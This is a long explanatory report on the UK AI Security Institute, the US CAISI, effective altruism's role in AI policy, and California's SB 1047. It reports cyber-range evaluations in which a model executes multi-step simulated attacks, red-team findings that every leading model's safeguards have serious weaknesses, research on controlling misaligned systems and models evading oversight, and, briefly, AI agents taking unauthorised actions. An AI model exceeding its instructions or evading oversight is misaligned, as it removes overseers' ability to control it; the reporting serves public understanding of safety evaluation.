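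The researchers used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. But a real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so the institute also built simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

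Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since the three successes account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, the seven failures must have averaged about 18, still more than Opus's average. Mythos could not finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

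These figures could overstate or understate Mythos's abilities. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-protected system. But the researchers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model continue.

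In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a gain at least that large would occur by chance almost one time in five if the two versions were equally capable. The Cooling Tower result matters more, because no model had completed it before.

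The newer Mythos also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models beat the institute's forecasts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was unclear whether they had set a new trend or made a single jump.

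Another of the institute's findings shows a limit to what its testing can achieve. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and remove their safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that two recent such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, repairing a closed model's safeguards delays wide access to a dangerous skill by only a few months, although that may be long enough for defenders to update their software.

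In August the institute reported on AI agents that take unauthorised actions. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. An agent's skill at hacking matters much more if it might also go beyond its instructions.

### What the findings changed

The best evidence that testing changes products comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Transformer has EA funding, but anyone can check the cards, which are public. Companies like to advertise outside scrutiny, but they have little reason to invent faults in their own products. The cards don't show whether the companies' own testers would have found the same faults a little later.

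Satariano and Mozur report that the institute found serious weaknesses in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. The finding supports the case for testing, but it also means that years of repairs have not produced a model that resists a determined team. The institute seems to make safeguards harder to defeat without making them reliable.

The evidence that the institute has changed a model's release is much weaker. Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos, and announced this before the institute published anything. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had used both Mythos and Fable before their release to identify risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's researchers may therefore have influenced Anthropic in private, but neither organisation has described a release that the researchers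 delayed or prevented.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

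The institute kept most of its safety research after the word "safety" was dropped from its name. In March 2025 it set out its approach to both misuse and loss of control. Its current research areas include alignment, methods of controlling a system that is somewhat misaligned, and a model's ability to copy itself or evade human oversight. ARC Evals and other partners with EA funding had brought these subjects to the taskforce in 2023. The continuation of this work suggests that ministers did not mean the new name to end the movement's intellectual influence, since they would have cut this work first.

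The new remit only partly answered the critics of 2023, who had wanted more attention to present harms. It covers fraud and child abuse images, which already have victims, and in December 2025 the institute described its work with other officials to prevent AI-generated abuse material. The institute has also published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which is relevant to the critics' worry about disinformation. But the remit dropped bias, one of their main examples, when the institute was renamed. The critics had also complained that the institute was too close to the companies. The renaming did not address this, since the institute still needed those companies' models.

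### The staff and effective altruism

Jade Leung has the clearest EA link among the institute's senior figures because she previously worked at GovAI. As chief technology officer, she helped build the institute's technical research and its programme of work, and she became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

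Few people with a background in EA-funded research have come as close to a head of government as she did. Her career is good evidence that such research can lead to power, as the movement's funders hoped when they paid to train people in AI policy, but it is little guide to what she recommended as an adviser. Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones across the country and securing an AI agreement with Ukraine, neither of which is an obvious EA project. No frontier AI bill appeared while she was the prime minister's adviser. She may have argued for one and lost, or she may have opposed the idea.

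The institute's other leaders have mostly come from government, universities and industry. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology investor who had advised a prime minister on AI. The two research directors are Chris Summerfield, who runs a laboratory at Oxford, and Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind. Nothing in the institute's short biographies of de Zoete, Summerfield and Mudigonda ties them to effective altruism. Hogarth is still the chair. Ollie Ilott, who directed the original taskforce, now leads the new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

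Less is public about the other technical staff. The institute says they come from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories, but that does not show how many had EA funding. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, since a high number could also result from the shortage of independent specialists that Hogarth faced in 2023.

### Advice without legal power

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for companies that make the most advanced AI. In March 2025, when an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark still spoke of the government's ambition to legislate for such systems. Her reply is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Her emphasis had changed by July, when she was asked directly about statutory powers for the institute.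 She said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

That approach suits a bank's credit-scoring software, which already has a regulator. It is less useful for a general model with a dangerous ability, because the danger exists before any bank or hospital adopts the model. Officials had studied alternatives. Antony Declercq, formerly the institute's head of institutional strategy, led the government's work on designing institutions for AI security regulation, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*.

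The argument over legislation is partly about how it would affect developers' cooperation with the institute. CFG suggested in 2024 that binding rules might damage the institute's good relations with developers but could also stop companies from abandoning their voluntary promises. Narayan said in August 2026 that he would consider compulsory testing before release if necessary, but the government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

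On the day of the government's update, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting. The delay may have been just bad administration, but it did not help an organisation whose main power is to inform decision-makers.

The institute's access also depends on the US government, which could forbid Anthropic from sharing its models even if the company wanted to. In the Lords debate in June, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen.

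The timing of the tests is another weakness. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A test just before release would miss anything a model had already done, including helping to build its successor. The institute's leaders raised this problem in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. Downing Street published the letter on 30 November 2026.

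The letter warned that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It described the outlook as highly uncertain and said that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the letter also found no reliable evidence that present safety methods would work on much more powerful systems. The institute was asking the government to prepare for a danger that it could measure only with the help of AI developers, who supplied much of the letter's evidence about AI's part in AI research.

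Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee the same day and said he would seek an international agreement at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. The agreement would require human control over AI, openness from developers and checks by independent experts. This is the clearest public case of the institute's advice reaching a prime minister, but the letter was not the only thing that prompted his warning. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline, and Burnham said the attack had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough, a writer for UnHerd, who credited the attack and the letter together with getting Burnham's attention.

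The institute next planned to draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, disclosing automated research and managing risk. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should stop relying on the laboratories' consent and make openness a condition of operating there. A forthcoming government cybersecurity bill would set stricter rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but none of the duties ITPro listed would require AI developers to submit models for testing.

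## The US institute, from its founding to the removal of its director

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the institute most of its work. Researchers at a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy had contributed to that order, so the movement was more closely involved in a legal text in Washington than it had been in London. The order lasted less than 15 months. In April 2026, the White House removed the institute's new director within days of his arrival.

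### The network in Washington

In autumn 2023, Politico described the movement's presence in the capital in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Much of the article concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort in 2022. By the time of the article, more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI with Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

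The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover the salaries of people who work in government. Other groups, such as TechCongress, also fund fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

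Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not select people for their belief in long-term risks and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

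A fellow's placement in an office does not show that the fellow worked on AI policy. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories and research. Congress never passed the Blumenthal and Hawley licensing scheme. The network had its clearest effect in the White House, through the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its research for the government.

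Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an effective altruism meeting in 2017 that government posts were "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists, and that even fairly junior ones carried great influence. At the time, he worked for a research agency of the intelligence services. Fox News reported the speech, along with an unnamed former defence official's claim that Matheny had since placed people who shared his fears about AI throughout the government. RAND replied that Matheny wanted talented young people to enter public service and thought good policy needed a wide range of views.

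Matheny later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then served in the Biden White House until June 2022. In spring 2023, after he had moved to RAND, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and he could spend both grants at his discretion. That September he joined the five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing RAND's findings and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.

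Matheny also brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, which is why the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) treats this as part of the same pattern. But the government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so unlike a Horizon fellow, Buchanan did not depend on a donor while in office. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

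### What Biden's order required and who helped to write it

Section 4 of the order covered frontier models. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to develop standards for safe AI. It also required companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to report how they protected the model and how it had performed in safety tests. These reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used. They did not give officials the power to refuse a licence or stop a release.

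In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) emphasised the reporting duty in its summary of the story. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the story in a letter that the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's finding that RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4, and he wrote that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's help.

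RAND has described a smaller role. Its spokesman first said that RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order, and that its researchers had supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Matheny could have stayed out of the work while his staff did it, and RAND could have supplied its expertise as a written draft. Although the White House asked first, RAND could still have had substantial influence, because an official who needs wording in a hurry may adopt most of what arrives. The disagreement is about how much of RAND's wording reached the final order, which only the drafts could settle. Cruz, Fox News and DailyAI all relied on the same Politico reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. RAND itself has confirmed that it contributed.

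Cruz made one argument of his own, pointing out that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel that September. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting must have been well advanced, and he may have been recommending measures that the White House had already accepted. Cruz also presented Section 4 as a plan to control speech, a description that fits poorly with a duty to report training runs and safety tests.

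Alstott's earlier proposal better shows the limits of RAND's influence. In April 2023 Alstott, whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licences would entrench the few companies that could get them. People with ties to the movement also disagreed about licensing. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it that June because it looked "like picking winners". Biden's order contained a milder duty to report instead of a licensing requirement.

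### An institute inside NIST

The Commerce Department placed the new institute within NIST to carry out its tasks under the order. NIST had a reputation for careful measurement and had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before most of the year's warnings. Because NIST was not a regulator, the institute could write guidelines and test models but could not compel anyone to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help, according to Fortune (2025), while Elon Musk's companies did not. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the first director. In March 2024 Schumer announced up to $10 million to set up the institute.

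The institute's connection with RAND had already caused trouble in December 2023, when members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST that it was planning research grants for the institute without announcing a competition. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND. The think tank had advised on the order and might have received money to carry it out, which would have called for an open competition even if no donor had been involved.

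### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano to lead the institute's work on AI safety. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and his Alignment Research Center had supplied testers to the British taskforce. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly chose him.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff.

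The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat cited at least two unnamed people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say they worked at NIST. After the appointment, Ars Technica looked for public statements by NIST staff who were thinking of leaving and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing. Some scientists may have objected in private, which could explain what VentureBeat's sources described, but there is no public evidence that anyone resigned.

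Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for one of the order's main tasks, testing whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Christiano had also led early work at OpenAI on training models from people's judgements of their answers, now a basic technique in the industry. Raimondo therefore had good reasons to hire him that were unrelated to effective altruism.

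Kaushik still sympathised with the worried scientists. NIST's work had always relied on methodical measurement, and the institute was going to test for risks that were still hypothetical. Anyone in the post would have faced this difficulty, whatever their philosophy. This is a stronger objection than the one about Christiano's associations, because a test for a danger nobody has seen depends heavily on the tester's guess about what the danger will look like.

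### The order's repeal and the first new name

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The reporting duty ended, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it. In February, Fortune warned that a round of federal dismissals might end the institute, since most of its staff were recent hires still on probation.

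In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, because its tests were voluntary. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the renaming more than cosmetic. However, two sources familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in summer 2026 that its testing and research had continued as under Biden. CAISI also took on work that suited the new administration, comparing Chinese models with American ones and publishing their security weaknesses.

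Christiano also stayed on after the change. In summer 2026, more than a year after the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name, Transformer still described him as CAISI's head of AI safety.

### Why Collin Burns lost the directorship

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out after four days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department gave no reason except that it wanted to move in a different direction, and that it said Burns had still been completing the formalities of joining. According to other accounts, he was already in charge when the White House told him to resign.

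The Washington Post reported that the White House acted once it realised that Burns had worked at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that the removal grew out of the administration's feud with the company (article also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

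The administration's feud with Anthropic arose because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". An official could therefore object to a former Anthropic employee leading CAISI for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The administration was not consistent about Anthropic, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model at the same time.

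Christiano's case also suggests that effective altruism was not the reason for Burns's removal. Christiano's ties to the movement were much better documented than Burns's, and press coverage had made them notorious, yet he kept his job. The comparison is not conclusive, because a director is more visible than a technical head and easier for the White House to replace. Dislike of the movement may also have made officials more hostile to Anthropic, whose ties to it were well known. But the White House memo on the movement came only in September, five months after the removal. On present evidence, the White House removed Burns because of Anthropic, and effective altruism contributed at most through the company's reputation.

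He was a specialist in frontier models. His replacement, Chris Fall, was an experienced science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

### The June 2026 order

Mythos did more than any advocate to change the administration's mind about testing. Officials thought its ability to find weaknesses in software made it a danger to national security and opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to about 120 companies instead of 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

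On 2 June Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, security agencies are to design the framework for judging the risks and set up a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity.

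Biden's order required companies to report their own test results, whereas Trump's asks for the model itself, a larger request with weaker legal backing. It is unclear how voluntary the reviews will be in practice. Semafor called them "nominally voluntary" in an article about the White House asking OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. A company that depends on the government for contracts and export permissions may find such requests hard to refuse.

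The order strengthened CAISI's rivals, even though CAISI looked like the natural body to do the testing. The Journal reported that the order was a victory for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who had wanted the evaluations to give more weight to security. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo published about the same time mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

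In May White House officials had already told CAISI to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. After the order, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The White House described this as many agencies working closely together. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied to preserve the centre's powers, which suggests it preferred familiar civilian testers to security officials who might delay a release.

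### The export controls on Anthropic

Later in June the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, had tested one of the models only days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The decision came from a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, wants a stronger CAISI and so has a reason to emphasise the centre's weakness. But the Journal had described the same loss of influence about two weeks earlier, using different sources.

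Fall had a larger part in the attempt to lift the controls. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he led discussions with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Transformer describes these as technical meetings and credits pressure from Bessent and Wiles with moving the Commerce Department. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) helps explain why they intervened. It reports that Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that Wiles had listened to him and helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

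CAISI could therefore tell officials what the models could do, but it had no say in what happened next. It also played at most a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. US law does not require anyone to request CAISI's findings or follow them.

### A second new name and no permanent director

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. Officials gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

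Members of Congress had begun to object to the ban on publishing. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research wherever possible. He argued in the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, that publication helped American developers. He also praised CAISI for exposing the weaknesses of Chinese models, so support for the institute no longer depended on sharing the fears that had led to its founding.

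By November 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. It still had no permanent director and was still not publishing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) added that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim comes from two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

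Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think being nearer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while she was the UK institute's chief technology officer, which gives the second view some support. But the UK institute publishes its test results, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers do. If CAISSI's assessments were not published, Americans could not tell whether the White House had ignored a warning or never received one.

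### Comparison with the UK institute

The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The figures differ because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year that Congress provides to the American institute. Transformer counts $15 million, adding $5 million a year from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing.

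The UK institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times $15 million, as Transformer says, and 8.8 times $10 million, so the Associated Press probably used a slightly lower British figure. Six is the better ratio for comparing what the institutes can spend this year, but eight or nine is better for comparing the money they can rely on, because the loan will run out.

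Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. It has almost six times the funding, so it can spend nearly twice as much per employee, and some of that money goes to outside researchers. The OpenAI and Anthropic system cards that list the British testers' findings include none from CAISI. The reason may be CAISI's smaller funding and staff, or the companies may not have published the findings it reported. CAISI's researchers have a good reputation, and Transformer counts them among the strongest technical experts in Washington.

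Two proposals in Congress would narrow the funding gap with Britain. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends. The legal basis might matter more than the money, because Trump could revoke Biden's order without Congress, and the institute still has no statute to protect it from the White House.

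### What the movement contributed

People with ties to effective altruism helped write the American policy, but they did not decide it. Biden signed the order, and Raimondo's department set up the institute and chose its staff. RAND's work on the order is better evidence of authorship than anything in the British case, because RAND concedes that its researchers contributed. The Horizon fellowships are much weaker evidence, since several of the fellows' offices described work with little connection to frontier AI.

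Licensing never got into the order, and the duty to report ended with the order in January 2025. The institute remained after that, as did its head of AI safety and its testing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. When Mythos appeared, the government already had people who knew how to test such a model, partly because it had hired Christiano two years before. The administration then made little use of their advice.

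Without effective altruism, others would probably have created a similar institute. NIST was already working on AI risk, the largest companies had promised Biden that they would share details of their models, and Harris was travelling to a summit where Britain was about to open its own institute. The June 2026 order is the best evidence that demand for testing did not depend on the movement. Trump had repealed the previous rules and his officials had just removed a director over his link to Anthropic, yet they asked for models before release as soon as one seemed able to break into important networks. Anthropic, which has many ties to effective altruism, played some part in that by withholding Mythos and publicising the danger, but the model's abilities would have alarmed security officials whoever had built it.

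Without effective altruism, the United States would probably still have had an institute in late 2023, but with a weaker reporting requirement or none, and fewer staff who had already tested frontier models. It might also have avoided the quarrels over RAND and Christiano, which gave Republicans such as Cruz a reason to treat AI safety as the project of a few rich donors.

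## SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024

In London and Washington, people with ties to effective altruism advised the officials who made the decisions. In California, a research group that had received money from Open Philanthropy set up a lobbying arm, which helped write and sponsored SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

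### How the bill began

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was already known for California's net neutrality law and for bills to make housing easier to build. In 2023 he went to a series of "A.I. salons" in the city, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a New York Times report that he got the idea for the bill there. The blog's author, who supported the bill, adds that one of his own ex-girlfriends once explained AI risk to Wiener. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Wiener said the issue came to him "organically" from startup founders and others who worked on AI in San Francisco. Some of those people may well have belonged to the effective altruism movement, but they are not named in any of these accounts.

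In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which outlines a future law so that people can comment before anyone writes the full text. The outline, which his office described in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, already contained much of SB 1047. Developers of frontier models would have to test them for dangerous abilities and disclose their safety plans to a reviewing body, and would be liable for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of their largest customers, and the state would build a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

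Months before he introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, his first outside adviser on record, which had clear ties to effective altruism. Its founder, Paul Christiano, praised the outline because it would make companies look for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities. Christiano joined the US institute in spring 2024.

### The early text

The March 2024 version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. It also covered models likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, so developers could not escape the rules by training more efficiently. Wiener told the committee that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations.

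Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out any "hazardous capability". This was defined as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. Comparably severe threats also counted.

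A developer that could rule out these dangers had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule them out, it could train the model only with protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written plan for testing it. It then had to test the finished model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certificates, write guidance and accredit outside inspectors. The bill also required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, to stop them from favouring some customers over others.

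### The text that passed

Legislators amended the bill at least six times between May and August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the positive safety determination and the clause on models with similar performance. To be covered, a model's training now had to both take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

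The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a developer would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and models trained with less computing would be exempt. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model would have taken on the developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

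The bill's main requirement was that developers write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms, which were much the same as those listed earlier, and when they would shut a model down. Developers would also have needed the ability to stop training the model and stop running every copy they controlled. The bill required them to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 and to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. It barred them from punishing employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers who told the state about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

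The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, that would be up to $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages. The law required developers to take "reasonable care", so someone misusing a model did not by itself mean its developer had broken the law. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its protocol was and how faithfully it had followed it.

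The legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept some of its functions. The existing Government Operations Agency would write binding audit rules and update the computing threshold, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve those rules.

### Who wrote it

Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the new lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Encode Justice, now called Encode, was Sneha Revanur's youth organisation. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Astral Codex Ten's author, who counts himself part of the AI safety community, describes the group as an ordinary progressive non-profit from outside that community.

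Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, claimed that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted it "in all but name". His article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, appeared in the technology magazine Pirate Wires, which had already made the claim in almost the same words that July. Ball referred his readers to that earlier reporting, so his article does not independently confirm the claim.

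Wiener contacted the center about regulating AI, according to *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024). Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said this was part of the reason for creating the fund. He also told Pirate Wires that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions about the bill's text.

The Action Fund very likely wrote a substantial part of the bill's early text, even if it needed the senator's consent to every line. Supporters of the bill have also described a large outside role in writing it. Astral Codex Ten credits the three sponsors with many of its specifics, and Wiener said after the veto that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it.

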